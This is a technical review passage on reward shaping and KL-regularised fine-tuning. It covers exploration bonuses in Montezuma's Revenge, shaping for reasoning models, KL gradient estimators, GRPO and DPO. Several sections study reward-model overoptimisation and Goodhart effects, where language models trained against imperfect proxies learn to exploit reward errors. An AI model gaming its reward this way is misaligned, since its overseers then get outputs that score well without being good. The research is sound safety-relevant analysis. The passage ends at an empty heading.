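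The humanoid's potentials depended only on its posture. Many exploration bonuses also depend on what the agent has seen before. *Random network distillation* (RND), for example, trains one network to predict the output of another network with fixed random weights. The agent's bonus is the prediction error, which is large in unfamiliar states and shrinks as they become familiar.

Such bonuses can change the optimal policy. An agent that finds a television showing static may watch it forever, because it can never predict the next image. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, agents trained with RND tend to seek out danger, a behavior known as "dancing with skulls". But points in this game are so rare that agents have trouble learning without some bonus.

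Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, used the game to compare four ways of adding RND bonuses while keeping the original optimum:

- Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation (PBIM, 2024) pays bonuses throughout the episode and takes them all back on the last step.
- Generalized Reward Matching (GRM, 2024) takes each bonus back after a fixed delay, or at the end of the episode if that comes sooner.
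- Policy-Invariant Explicit Shaping (PIES, 2022) multiplies the bonus by a coefficient that falls to zero during training.
- Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Shaping (ADOPS), their own method, changes a bonus only when it would alter which actions look better than the policy's average.

PBIM failed because of discounting. To cancel a bonus from k steps earlier, the final step has to subtract the bonus divided by γᵏ. In the tests where PBIM had worked, the longest episode lasted 640 steps, so at γ = 0.99 the oldest bonus grows by a factor of about 620. Episodes of Montezuma's Revenge can last 4,500 steps, which makes the factor more than 10¹⁹. Forbes and colleagues saw final rewards of roughly that size. The cancellation is exact in theory, but no network can learn from rewards this large. The policy quickly converged to a single action, standing still, and the agent never scored a point.

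A shorter delay avoids the explosion, and GRM did best with a delay of one step. The agent then loses 1/0.99 times each bonus on the step after receiving it. From any step onward, the discounted sum of future bonuses and deductions is the same whatever the agent does, so a learner with exact value estimates would ignore the bonuses. The proof works because the deductions remove the long-run incentive to explore, which the bonuses were added to create.

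PIES's guarantee concerns the limit, because the reward eventually contains no bonus. PIES came out of work showing that an earlier method, which was supposed to preserve the optimal policy, could alter it. As Bahrpeyma recounts, that method converted arbitrary advice into a changing potential. In Montezuma's Revenge, Forbes and colleagues faded the RND bonus to zero by the halfway point of training. The agents did well at first, got rapidly worse as the bonus neared zero, and never recovered.

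ADOPS uses two *critics*, one network that estimates future game rewards and another that estimates future bonuses. Suppose the policy's average value in some state is 10 in game rewards and 3 in bonuses, for a total of 13. An action worth 8 in game rewards and 7 in bonuses totals 15, so the bonus would make a worse-than-average action look better than average. ADOPS then cuts the bonus by slightly more than 2, which puts the total just below 13. If the action were worth only 4 in bonuses, the total would be 12 and ADOPS would not change the bonus. For actions worth at least 10 in game rewards, ADOPS raises the bonus if necessary to keep the total at or above 13.

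The proof for ADOPS assumes that values are exact and that the learner never settles on a policy if changing one action in one state would clearly improve it. Forbes and colleagues consider the second assumption reasonable for a learner that has converged, but a run that stops early may not satisfy it. They also tested ADOPES, a variant that phases in the correction gradually because the critics are poor at the start of training.

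| Method | Runs | Average game score compared with plain RND |
|---|---|---|
| PBIM, two versions | 1 each | Never scored |
| GRM, with the average bonus subtracted | 10 | Lower (p = 0.009) |
| GRM, without this subtraction | 10 | Lower (p = 0.031) |
| PIES | 20 | Lower (p = 0.059) |
| ADOPS | 20 | Higher |
| ADOPES | 20 | Higher (p = 0.038) |

Plain RND, which has no guarantee, beat three of the methods that have one. The evidence that ADOPES beats plain RND is modest, since this is one of several comparisons and its p-value is not far below 0.05. The advantage of ADOPES over PIES is much clearer, with a p-value of about 0.000002. Both ADOPES and PIES start with the full bonus and end with a guarantee, but ADOPES keeps giving bonuses that do not conflict with the game rewards.

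The size of the bonus also mattered. A version of ADOPES with half the usual bonus learned faster than the others, and Forbes and colleagues think PIES did well early on because its bonus passed through better values as it shrank to zero.

### Where deep-learning systems depart from the proof

Several standard parts of a deep-learning system can stop the potentials from cancelling as the shaping proof requires, or make the cancellation irrelevant to what the network learns.

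**Changing potentials and replay buffers.** When potentials change over time, the theorem requires the potential subtracted when the agent leaves a state to equal the one added when it arrived. This is easy to get wrong with a replay buffer. Suppose an agent moves from A to B and back, A has potential 0, B has potential 2, and discounting is negligible. The shaping rewards are +2 and −2, which cancel. Later, the potential of B rises to 5. If the system recomputes the stored rewards but updates only the potential of the state being entered, they become +5 and −2. Each loop then gives a net shaping reward of 3, so the agent is rewarded for going in circles, as in the bicycle example.

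Bahrpeyma compares two safer options. The first is to store each reward as the agent originally received it. The rewards then cancel along the original path, but a random batch mixes rewards from many versions of the potential, so the network's learning target keeps changing. The second is to recompute both potentials in every stored step with the current version. Each version then defines a valid shaping problem, but the agent must learn a sequence of different problems. Bahrpeyma found no controlled study of which option works better.

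The ambiguity affects published claims. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* describes a system that periodically retrains its potential and recomputes the rewards in its buffer. The paper bases its claim on the theorem for changing potentials. Bahrpeyma could not tell from the description which potentials the system recomputes, but argues that the theorem would not establish the claim either way.

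**Critics.** Most deep methods use *bootstrapping*, which trains a value estimate partly on the network's own estimate for a later state. In the humanoid experiment, PPO collected only 24 steps before each update and relied on a critic to estimate the rewards after that. With shaping, the critic has to learn V(s) − Φ(s) instead of V(s). If it has not yet learned the −Φ(s) part, nothing cancels the potential at the end of the 24 steps, and the policy update favours actions that lead to high-potential states. This can speed up learning, but it can also teach bad habits if the potential is misleading.

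Some systems use the critic's estimate as the potential, so the reward that trains the critic depends on the critic. Researchers have analysed this feedback loop for learners that store values in a table, but Bahrpeyma notes that the usual theory doesn't cover the loop when it is combined with neural networks, bootstrapping and replay. He also argues that when a potential depends on the learner's internal state, any guarantee applies to a larger problem that includes this state and does not automatically carry over to the original task.

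**Normalisation and clipping.** Many systems divide rewards by a running estimate of how much they vary. Bahrpeyma warns that this can change the relative size of the task reward and the shaping reward. A changing divisor can also prevent the shaping rewards from cancelling exactly. If the divisor doubles between the agent's arrival in a state and its departure, the departure removes only half of the potential that the arrival added. The divisor usually changes far more slowly, so the error within one episode is likely to be small.

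Clipping is riskier because it can change the task. The standard RND setup clips each game reward to between −1 and 1, so the agent cannot distinguish a reward of 1,000 from one of 2,000. Forbes and colleagues avoided this by dividing game rewards by 1,000 instead. This division doesn't change how policies rank by game score, but they found that the agent performed significantly worse without it.

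A designer who writes the potential by hand can set it to zero in terminal states. A network trained to predict a potential will not usually output zero there, so the designer has to impose that value separately.

### Shaping the reasoning of language models

A language model's response is an episode with a definite end. The state is the question and the text so far, and each action adds a *token* (a word or part of a word). Many reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, learn from a *verifiable reward*, which is 1 if an automatic checker accepts the final answer and 0 otherwise. A clear argument and a rambling one get the same reward if both reach the right answer.

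Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning*, added a reward for the quality of the reasoning. They trained a scoring model on about 103,000 pairs of responses, all with correct answers, to prefer reasoning that was efficient and coherent. If q is this model's score, squeezed into the range from 0 to 1, their reward for a whole response is

r = v × (0.8 + 0.2q),

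where v is the checker's verdict. A wrong answer earns 0, and a correct one earns between 0.8 and 1.

This reward can have different optimal policies from the checker alone, contrary to a theorem presented by Zhang and colleagues. For example, two correct responses to the same question might have quality scores of 0.9 and 0.1. The checker gives both a reward of 1, so a policy that always writes either one is optimal. Under the new reward they earn 0.98 and 0.82, so only the policy that always writes the first can be optimal.

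The proof goes wrong at the end of the response. It uses the quality score of the text so far as the potential and sets it to zero for the bare question, so the shaping rewards add up to the potential of the finished response, apart from a discount factor. The proof requires this final potential to be zero, but it is the quality score of the whole response, which is the bonus the method is meant to give. The proof also subtracts the potential from every Q-value and treats the result as the solution to the shaped problem. That fails for a finished response, whose remaining value must be zero because nothing follows it.

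The potential is also not a function of the state, because it includes the checker's verdict on the final answer, which is not yet settled while the model is still writing. The same half-finished response would have one potential if it went on to a correct answer and another if it did not.

Setting the potential to zero at the end would repair the proof but make the method useless, because the shaping rewards would then add up to zero for every response. Zhang and colleagues trained their models with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares the total rewards of several responses to the same question. Shaping would leave those totals unchanged, so training would be the same as with the checker alone.

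A weaker guarantee does hold. If a model can answer every question correctly, the best policy under the new reward also does so, and favours the correct responses with the highest quality scores. Otherwise, the bonus can reduce accuracy. A policy that is right 90% of the time with quality scores of 0.1 earns an average reward of 0.9 × 0.82 = 0.738, while one that is right 80% of the time with scores of 0.9 earns 0.8 × 0.98 = 0.784. The loss is limited because the most accurate policy available earns at least 0.8 times its accuracy, and no policy earns more than its own accuracy. The policy with the highest reward must therefore be at least 80% as accurate as the most accurate one.

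The experiments showed no such loss. For three models, the new reward raised average accuracy by about two to four percentage points over the checker alone, both on mathematics tests and on science and general reasoning tests. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for example, went from 20.4% to 24.2% in mathematics. For the one model with plotted training curves, the quality score rose throughout training with the new reward but soon levelled off with the checker alone. These gains are good reasons to use the bonus, but they come from changing the objective.

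Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Length Value Model*, train a model to predict how much of a response remains. For L remaining tokens, the target is −(1 − γᴸ), which is close to −1 when the end is far away and rises to 0 at the end. They propose using the prediction as a potential, with the prediction model frozen during training and the potential correctly fixed at zero once the response is complete.

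With γ = 0.999 and 1,000 tokens expected to remain, the potential is about −0.63. A token that cuts the expected remainder to 500 earns a shaping reward of about 0.24, while one that starts a long digression earns a negative reward. Over the whole response, the discounted shaping rewards add up to 0.63, however long the response is. An explicit length penalty, by contrast, changes the objective. The paper's comparisons include ART, a model that other researchers trained with such a penalty. On a set of competition mathematics problems, ART's responses averaged 5,599 tokens, down from 6,595 for the model it started from, but its accuracy fell from 60% to 51%.

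The paper proposes the shaping scheme but reports no reinforcement learning with it. The scheme requires the task to use the same discount factor as the potential. If the task reward were undiscounted, as it is when a single score covers the whole response, the agent would receive an extra shaping reward of (1 − γ)|Φ(s)| for each unfinished state after the first, because the potential is negative. A signal meant to reward progress toward the end would then favour longer responses.

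## The KL penalty in language-model fine-tuning

Unlike potential-based shaping, the KL penalty usually added to the reward in language-model fine-tuning changes the optimal policy, but a short formula describes the new optimum exactly. An engineer therefore knows what a perfectly trained model would do and can ask how close real training comes.

Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the basic procedure, known as RLHF, in three steps. Engineers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human judgements about which responses are better and fit a *reward model* to those judgements. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to train the language model to write responses that the reward model scores highly. The reward model is at best a proxy for what people want, and a language model trained hard enough against it will learn to write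 responses that it mistakenly scores highly. Engineers therefore often subtract a penalty that grows as the language model moves away from the *reference policy*, which is usually the language model as it was before the reinforcement learning step.

### The objective and its optimum

For a given prompt, let π(y) be the probability that the model writes response y, π_ref(y) the probability under the reference policy, and r(y) the reward. The KL divergence

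KL(π‖π_ref) = Σ π(y) ln(π(y)/π_ref(y))

measures how far the model has moved, in nats. It is zero if the two policies are identical. A model that always writes a response that the reference writes once in 1,000 times has a KL of ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats. Fine-tuning maximises

J(π) = (average reward under π) − β KL(π‖π_ref),

where β sets the strength of the penalty.

To find the best policy, define

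π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(y) = β ln(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β ln Z. Substituting this for the reward in J cancels the π_ref terms and leaves

J(π) = β ln Z − β KL(π‖π*).

Any policy's objective value is lower than that of π* by β times its KL divergence from π*. This divergence is positive unless the two policies are identical, so π* is the only optimal policy. In *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, Tang and Munos (2025) use the divergence to measure how close small training runs come to the optimum.

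Under π*, two responses with the same reward keep the relative probabilities they had under the reference. π* also stays within the reference's *support*, the set of responses to which the reference gives positive probability. This excludes few responses, since a language model gives almost any string of tokens some positive probability. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, π* cannot raise or lower any response's probability by more than a factor of exp(1/β). This factor is about 22,000 for β = 0.1, but for β = 0.001 it has 435 digits, which is too large to limit anything in practice.

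The formula doesn't show that training reaches π*, or that r measures what people want. Two policies with the same J are equally far from π*, but they can differ from it in different ways. Brown, Wells and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularised Q-Learning*, fine-tuned 1-billion-parameter models with PPO and with a method that learns Q-values. The two methods optimised the penalised objective about equally well, but an AI judge consistently preferred the responses of the models trained with Q-values.

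### A good response that training may never sample

Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses. Response A has reward 0 and reference probability 0.999, and response B has reward 1 and reference probability 0.001. With β = 0.1, the optimum gives B a weight of 0.001 × e¹⁰ ≈ 22 and A a weight of 0.999. B's probability is therefore about 22/23, or 96%.

A model that learns from its own samples has to write B before it can learn that B is better. It starts at the reference policy, where the gradient of the penalty is zero. Writing A earns a reward of 0, which also changes nothing, so the model stays at the reference policy until it first writes B. The chance that 500 samples all miss B is 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or 61%. In those runs, the final model is identical to the initial one, and J is 0.001 instead of the possible 0.314. The training log shows a constant reward and a KL of zero, as it would if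 B did not exist.

Sampling B once is rarely enough either. With a softmax policy and a learning rate of 0.1, the first sample raises B's probability only from 0.001 to about 0.0012. With exact gradients, learning would no longer depend on chance, but it would still be slow. The two-action learner described earlier took 506 units of time to get from a probability of 0.001 to one half, and the KL penalty lengthens this to about 576 because it pulls the policy back as B becomes more common.

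Changing β changes the optimal policy but doesn't make B any easier to find. The optimal policy gives B a probability of 13% at β = 0.2 and 99.9998% at β = 0.05, but in both cases 500 samples from the reference have a 61% chance of missing B. More generally, suppose one response has a reward of 1, all others have a reward of 0, and the reference gives the rewarded response a probability of exp(−1/β). Then π* gives it a probability of about one half, but finding it by sampling from the reference takes about exp(1/β) samples on average, which is 22,000 for β = 0.1 and 485 million for β = 0.05.

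Li, Oh and Li (2025), in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*, cite a more general result by Xie and colleagues that if a model explores only through its own randomness, the number of samples it needs can grow exponentially with 1/β. Researchers have tried to fix this by adding an exploration bonus when they fit the reward model. Li and colleagues proved that, with a KL penalty, one common form of this bonus leads to the same policies as no bonus. Invariance is a defect here because the bonus was meant to change which responses the model tries.

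### Gradients that enforce a different penalty

Training can move a model toward the wrong target even if the model samples every response. There are too many possible responses to compute the KL exactly, so training software estimates it from samples and differentiates the estimate. Tang and Munos found that differentiating the estimate often gives the wrong gradient, including in popular open-source projects and in the published pseudocode for GRPO. Let ρ = π(y)/π_ref(y) for a response y sampled from the current model. The three common estimates are called k1, k2 and k3.

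| Estimate | Formula | Average value | Average gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | ln ρ | Correct | Zero |
| k2 | ½(ln ρ)² | Biased | Correct |
| k3 | ln ρ + 1/ρ − 1 | Correct | That of KL(π_ref‖π) |

An estimate of the KL can have the correct average and still give the wrong gradient, because the KL depends on the policy in two ways. The policy appears in the formula for ρ, and it also determines which responses the model samples. Differentiating the estimate accounts only for the formula. For k1, this gives the gradient of ln π(y), which averages to zero because the probabilities sum to 1. A k1 penalty differentiated this way therefore only adds noise.

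With k3, training penalises the divergence in the opposite direction, from the reference to the model. The optimum becomes

π_rev(y) = β π_ref(y) / (λ − r(y)),

where λ is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. In the example with responses A and B, the two optima differ as follows.

| β | Probability of B with the intended penalty | Probability of B with the reversed penalty |
|---|---|---|
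| 0.05 | 99.9998% | 95% |
| 0.1 | 96% | 90% |
| 0.2 | 13% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 0.7% | 50% |

The reversed penalty mainly discourages the model from abandoning responses that the reference often writes, and does little to stop a rare response from becoming common. If an engineer chose β = 0.2 to keep B rare, the model would instead write B four times out of five.

Tang and Munos confirmed the effect in simulations with 100 possible actions, where training with k3 converged to π_rev. With language models, the effect depended on how far the model moved. When they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics problems with β = 0.001, k3 gave about the same reward for a given KL as the correct gradient. They suggest this is probably because the two directions of the divergence are nearly equal when the policies are close. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter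 one by minimising the KL between them. These models started far apart, and training with k3 made little progress.

A second fault affects even k2. The KL of a whole response is the expected sum of the KLs at each token. Many systems differentiate each token's term separately, which ignores how an early token affects what follows. A first word may be almost as likely under the model as under the reference, but lead to text where the two differ greatly. In the imitation experiment, gradients that included this effect reduced the KL faster. One way to include it is to subtract β ln ρ for the whole response from the reward, treating it as a constant when differentiating. The ordinary policy gradient then accounts for both the sampling and the later tokens.

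### The penalty as a form of early stopping

The best-known test of the penalty is in Gao, Schulman and Hilton's *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), which examines how true quality changes as a model trains against an imperfect reward model. Human judgements were too expensive, so the researchers used a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the "gold" standard. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, most of which they used to train smaller proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then trained a 1.2-billion-parameter language model against each proxy with PPO and tracked its proxy and gold scores.

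The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL from the initial model, the gold score closely followed

R(d) = d(a − b ln d),

which peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1). The coefficient b was smaller for larger proxies, so their gold scores peaked later and higher. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the same curve to methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model.

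Gao and colleagues ran most of these experiments with no KL penalty. When they added penalties of different strengths, the gold score still depended only on the model's KL from its starting point. A stronger penalty made the KL level off sooner, and the gold score levelled off with it. An engineer could have reached the same gold score by stopping an unpenalised run at the same KL. At a given KL, the penalty raised the proxy score but not the gold score, which widened the gap between them.

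Gao and colleagues warned that this result might be particularly sensitive to their training settings. Their unpenalised runs were also partly constrained, because PPO's limit on each update slows the growth of the KL divergence from the initial model. In their experiments, this limit seemed to cause less overoptimisation than an explicit penalty.

The equivalence cannot hold exactly for every reward. If the earlier example also includes a response C, with a reward of 0.9 and a reference probability of 0.01 taken from A's, then B is a tenth as likely as C under the reference. At β = 0.1, the optimum raises the ratio of B's probability to C's from 0.1 to 0.27, because B has the higher reward. An unpenalised policy gradient initially lowers this ratio, because the model writes C ten times as often and C's score therefore rises about nine times as fast. A run that stops early can have the same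 KL as π* and still almost never write B. Gao and colleagues compared average gold scores, which can match even when the policies differ in this way.

More recent experiments without a penalty show the same rise and fall. In *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026) trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model against a proxy that agreed with their gold model on 85.7% of comparisons. Averaged over five runs, the gold score peaked at 1.20 above its starting value with PPO, at a KL of about 27 nats, and at 1.27 above it with GRPO, at about 39 nats. The best KL at which to stop therefore depends on the algorithm as well as the reward model, so an engineer cannot reuse one algorithm's KL limit for another.

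### Does limiting drift prevent collapse?

The practical defence of the penalty doesn't require training to reach π*. Reward models learn from responses like those of the reference policy, so they should be most accurate near it. Wang and colleagues make this argument precise with a standard inequality. If h(y) is the size of the reward model's error on response y, then for any λ > 0,

(average of h under π) ≤ [KL(π‖π_ref) + ln(average of exp(λh) under π_ref)] / λ.

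The inequality holds for any policy that training produces, converged or not, so it is more useful for a real run than the formula for π*. But it is loose at the KL values real runs reach. If the errors under the reference follow a normal distribution, it limits the average error to about 1.8 standard deviations at a KL of 1 nat. At 27 nats, where Wang and colleagues' PPO runs performed best, the limit is about 7.4 standard deviations. To use the inequality, the engineer must also know how large the errors are under the reference.

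Reasoning models trained with an automatic checker provide a different test. Engineers often train them with a very weak KL penalty or none. DeepSeek-R1 used β = 0.001, and DAPO, a popular variant of GRPO, has no KL term. *ARMOR* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, trained with DAPO, kept improving on its training problems while its accuracy on AIME24, a set of competition problems, peaked and then fell. The checker used the same standard of correctness for both sets, so the decline was not the usual problem of a faulty proxy.

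Training resumed from the best checkpoint, which became the new reference policy, with penalties of different strengths. With β at 0.001, 0.01 or 0.1, the decline still occurred, but later. With β = 1, accuracy stayed stable but no longer improved. When the penalty instead measured distance from the original base model, performance quickly deteriorated.

Huang and colleagues attribute the failure to the direction of the KL penalty. Suppose the reference model uses four solution methods equally often, and the fine-tuned model uses one of them 99.7% of the time and each of the others 0.1%. The penalised divergence, KL(π‖π_ref), is 1.36 nats. If the share of each rare method falls to one in a million, KL(π‖π_ref) rises only to 1.39 nats, while the reverse divergence, KL(π_ref‖π), rises from 3.8 to 9.0 nats. The penalty therefore does little to stop a model from dropping a method that has already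 become rare. Their measurements fit this account, since stronger penalties sharply reduced KL(π‖π_ref) but had much less effect on KL(π_ref‖π).

Every correct answer to a training problem earns the same reward from the checker, so the optimum π* keeps all correct answers in their original proportions and does not explain the loss of methods. If the model did abandon some correct methods, the likely causes are limited sampling, shared parameters and incomplete training. Consistent with this, Huang and colleagues stopped the decline just by adding one correct response from the reference policy to each group of responses used for training. Combined with a change to the loss function, this raised accuracy on AIME24 from 37.1% to 43.0%. They chose checkpoints by their AIME24 scores, which inflates that figure, but accuracy also rose from 15.2% to 18.1% on AIME25 and from 69.4% to 76.1% on AMC,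 another mathematics competition.

Huang and colleagues saw the same pattern with k2 and k3, and concluded that the problem is the KL objective, not the estimator. That conclusion is too strong if they applied both estimates token by token, as GRPO-style losses usually do, because neither would then give the full gradient that Tang and Munos derived. The experiment is good evidence against the penalty as engineers commonly implement it, but weaker evidence against the objective.

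*Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning with an Online Refiner* (Ma, Pu and colleagues, 2026) gives the defence stronger support. The team trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with PPO on dialogue and on programming problems. Without a penalty, the reward rose at first and then suddenly dropped as the KL shot up. With a fixed KL penalty, training stayed stable, but both the reward and the KL soon levelled off. The unpenalised version collapsed even though an idealised form of PPO without the penalty provably converges to the optimal policy. Limiting the distance from a fixed reference breaks that proof, but the penalised version remained usable.

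Ma and colleagues also tested a constraint that adapts during training. The reference model corrects only the errors in each response, and the fine-tuned model then learns from the corrected version if it gets a higher reward. With this constraint, the reward kept rising without a collapse even though the KL also kept rising, so distance from the reference was not harmful in itself. A fixed penalty discourages useful changes along with harmful ones. An engineer who saves checkpoints can also recover from a collapse by going back to an earlier one.

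### Heavy-tailed reward errors

Better training would not help if the penalised optimum were itself a bad policy. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, study when this can happen. They write the proxy reward as U = V + X, where V is the true value of a response and X is the reward model's error. The answer depends on whether the error is *heavy-tailed*, meaning that the probability of an error above x shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential function of x.

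If the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average reward while its KL divergence from the reference is as close to zero as one likes. The proof works by moving a little probability to responses with extreme rewards. Suppose the chance of a reward above x is 1/x³, so that the reference policy exceeds 1,000 once in a billion responses. Raising that chance to 1% adds about 15 to the average reward and gives a KL of 0.15 nats. Raising the chance of a reward above one million to 1 in 100,000 also adds about 15, but gives a KL of only 0.0003 nats. If the tail were exponential, with a chance of e^(−x), each of these changes would give a KL of about 10 nats.

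When the extreme rewards come from errors, a policy can gain enormous proxy reward this way while its true value stays about the same as the reference's. The formula for π* also fails, because Z is infinite and the objective has no maximum. A language model with a length limit has finitely many responses, so an optimum exists, but if the rewards are extreme enough, it still favours the responses with the largest errors. When the error is heavy-tailed, the inequality behind the practical defence also fails, because the average of exp(λh) is infinite for every λ.

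Kwa and colleagues also proved that if the error and the true value are independent and both light-tailed, and the true value has no upper limit, then the true value under π* grows without bound as β approaches zero.

"Catastrophic Goodhart" looks for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, and finds mostly light ones. On 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model, the larger reward model's scores were close to a normal distribution. Its scores on random strings of tokens were more ambiguous. A targeted search for high-scoring strings found one that scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33. That string was so improbable that writing it 1% of the time would require 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. The search covered a tiny fraction of the possible strings, so more extreme ones remain possible.

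The positive result requires errors to be independent of true value as well as light-tailed, so light tails alone do not make the penalty sufficient. Kwa and colleagues think the independence assumption fails in practice, which would explain why Gao and colleagues saw the gold score fall. Responses with large errors may share features, such as excessive length, that make them worse.

Capping the reward removes heavy tails, and a checker's reward of 0 or 1 has none. But a cap can also introduce an error. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a trading system, whose true profits and losses are heavy-tailed. If its reward is capped, a ruinous loss is penalized no more than a large one.

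## Rewards and losses that share an optimum but train different models

Many rewards and losses have the same KL-regularised optimum. The simplest case is adding a constant c to the reward of every response to a prompt. In the formula for π*, this multiplies both each response's weight and the normalising constant Z by exp(c/β), so every probability is unchanged. The constant can differ from prompt to prompt, because the model does not choose its prompts. The objective also rises by the same amount for every policy, so exact gradients do not change. As with potential-based shaping, any effect on training must come from sampling or from errors in value estimates.

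### One update with shifted rewards

Suppose a model writes responses A and B with probability 50% each, and B's reward is higher by 1. The model samples one response and takes a policy gradient step with a learning rate of 0.1. It starts at the reference policy, where the KL penalty has no gradient. The table shows the probability of B after the step.

| Sampled response | Rewards 0 and 1 | Rewards 5 and 6 | Either pair, minus its average |
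|---|---|---|---|
| A (worse) | 50% | 38% | 51% |
| B (better) | 52% | 65% | 51% |

As in the earlier two-action example, the shift leaves the average update unchanged, but sampling A now makes A more likely, so individual runs soon diverge. With rewards of 5 and 6, about 22% of runs sample A three times in a row, which cuts B's probability to about 24%. With rewards of 0 and 1, three samples of A leave B's probability at 50%.

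The last column subtracts a *baseline*, here the average reward of 0.5 or 5.5. Sampling A then makes A less likely, and the shift has no effect. PPO gets its baseline from a critic, which has to learn the average reward for each prompt. If the critic initially predicts 0 everywhere, A's estimated advantage starts at 5 and falls as the critic learns.

Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization*, call two reward functions equivalent if they differ by an amount that depends only on the prompt. The usual loss for training a reward model is the same for both functions, because it compares responses to the same prompt. But Wu and colleagues proved that PPO can make different updates from the same responses under two equivalent rewards if the critic starts with the same values in both runs. Shifting the critic's initial values along with the rewards would remove the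 difference, much as changing the initial Q-values has the same effect as adding a potential in Wiewiora's result.

Their own method samples two responses to each prompt and uses only the difference in reward, so the shift cancels. In a question-answering test, GPT-4 preferred its responses to PPO's 57% of the time. But the main experiments compared different algorithms without running PPO on shifted rewards, so they don't show how much of the gain came from invariance.

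Many PPO implementations also normalise the advantages in each batch, which removes any overall shift and rescales them. Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, measured the effect of such details by training a 34-billion-parameter Code Llama model on programming problems, with a reward of 10 for passing every test and 0 otherwise. Before training, the model solved 38.6% of the introductory problems within five attempts. Basic PPO reduced this to 18.0%. The model solved 38.1% when trained with normalised advantages, and 42.3% when trained with larger batches as well. All these runs used the same reward, but an engineer who tried only basic PPO would have concluded that training on this reward made the model worse.

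### GRPO and the opposite mismatch

GRPO does without a critic. For each prompt, it samples a group of responses and gives response i the advantage

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − average reward in the group) / (standard deviation in the group + ε),

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. In a group of eight responses where one earns 1 and the others 0, the successful response has an advantage of 2.65 and each of the others −0.38. The advantages would be the same with rewards of 6 and 5. *Optimizing Safe and Aligned Language Generation* (2025) counts this as a strength, since the normalisation reduces the influence of a reward model's scale and bias.

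But the normalisation also removes differences that affect the optimum. Doubling every reward has the same effect on π* as halving β. In the example from the previous section, where the reference writes the better response once in 1,000 times, doubling the rewards at β = 0.2 raises that response's optimal probability from 13% to 96%. The normalised advantages stay the same, apart from the negligible effect of ε. In the usual form of GRPO, which *Reinforce to Learn, Elect to Reason* (2026) sets out, the KL penalty is a separate term outside the normalisation, so doubling the rewards doesn't change it either, and the two objectives train the same model despite their different optima.

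The formula for π* therefore does not describe the policy that GRPO reaches. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (2025) shows that the effective weight of the KL penalty depends on the spread of the rewards. For a reward of 0 or 1 and a large group, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), where p is the share of successful responses. Dividing the rewards by this number has the same effect on the update's direction as multiplying β by it. The effective penalty is 0.5β when the model succeeds half the time, but only about 0.1β when it succeeds 99% of the time. A variant called Dr. GRPO subtracts the average reward but does not divide by the standard deviation, so adding a constant to every reward still has no effect, but rescaling the rewards does.

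### Deriving DPO from the same optimum

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, takes advantage of the fact that constants cancel. It trains a language model on human comparisons without a separate reward model. Its starting point is the *Bradley-Terry model*, in which a person prefers response y_w to response y_l with probability

σ(r(y_w) − r(y_l)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

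If one response's reward is higher by 1, people prefer it 73% of the time.

As the previous section showed, r(y) = β ln(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β ln Z. The last term is the same for both responses, so it disappears from the difference. DPO puts the model being trained, π, in place of π* and minimises

−ln σ(β ln(π(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)) − β ln(π(y_l)/π_ref(y_l)))

over all the labelled pairs. This is ordinary supervised learning, with no sampling and no critic.

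*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives conditions under which DPO is as good as training a reward model and then optimising against it, because both reach π*. Preferences must follow the Bradley-Terry model, and there must be unlimited comparisons between responses sampled from the reference policy. The reward model must be able to represent the true reward, and the policy network π*. Both methods must optimise their losses exactly.

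If a network is too limited, the two methods may no longer be equivalent, and either can produce the better policy. If only the policy network is too limited, the two-stage method still learns the true reward and finds the best policy that network can represent. DPO finds the policy that best fits the comparisons, which can be worse. If only the reward model is too limited, DPO still reaches π*, while the two-stage method may optimise the wrong reward.

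With limited data, the methods can give different results even when both networks are adequate. Shi and colleagues constructed a task with d features, only k of which affect the reward. With n comparisons, DPO's estimation error is at least of order d/n, while a reward model that exploits the sparsity can reduce the error to about k ln(d)/n. If 10 of 10,000 features matter, DPO needs about 100 times as many comparisons to reach the same error, ignoring constants.

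Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, add the condition that the optimal policy π* must give the preferred response a higher probability than the other. This condition fails if the reference policy favours the worse response strongly enough, but the derivation of DPO doesn't need it. In the example with β = 0.2, π* gives the better response a probability of only 13%. If people prefer that response in 73% of a very large number of comparisons, the DPO loss is also lowest when the model gives it a probability of 13%. Both methods leave the worse response more likely because both account for the same KL penalty. Yang and colleagues are right, however, that a falling DPO loss does not show that the model has come to favour the preferred response.

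### Responses that the data leave out

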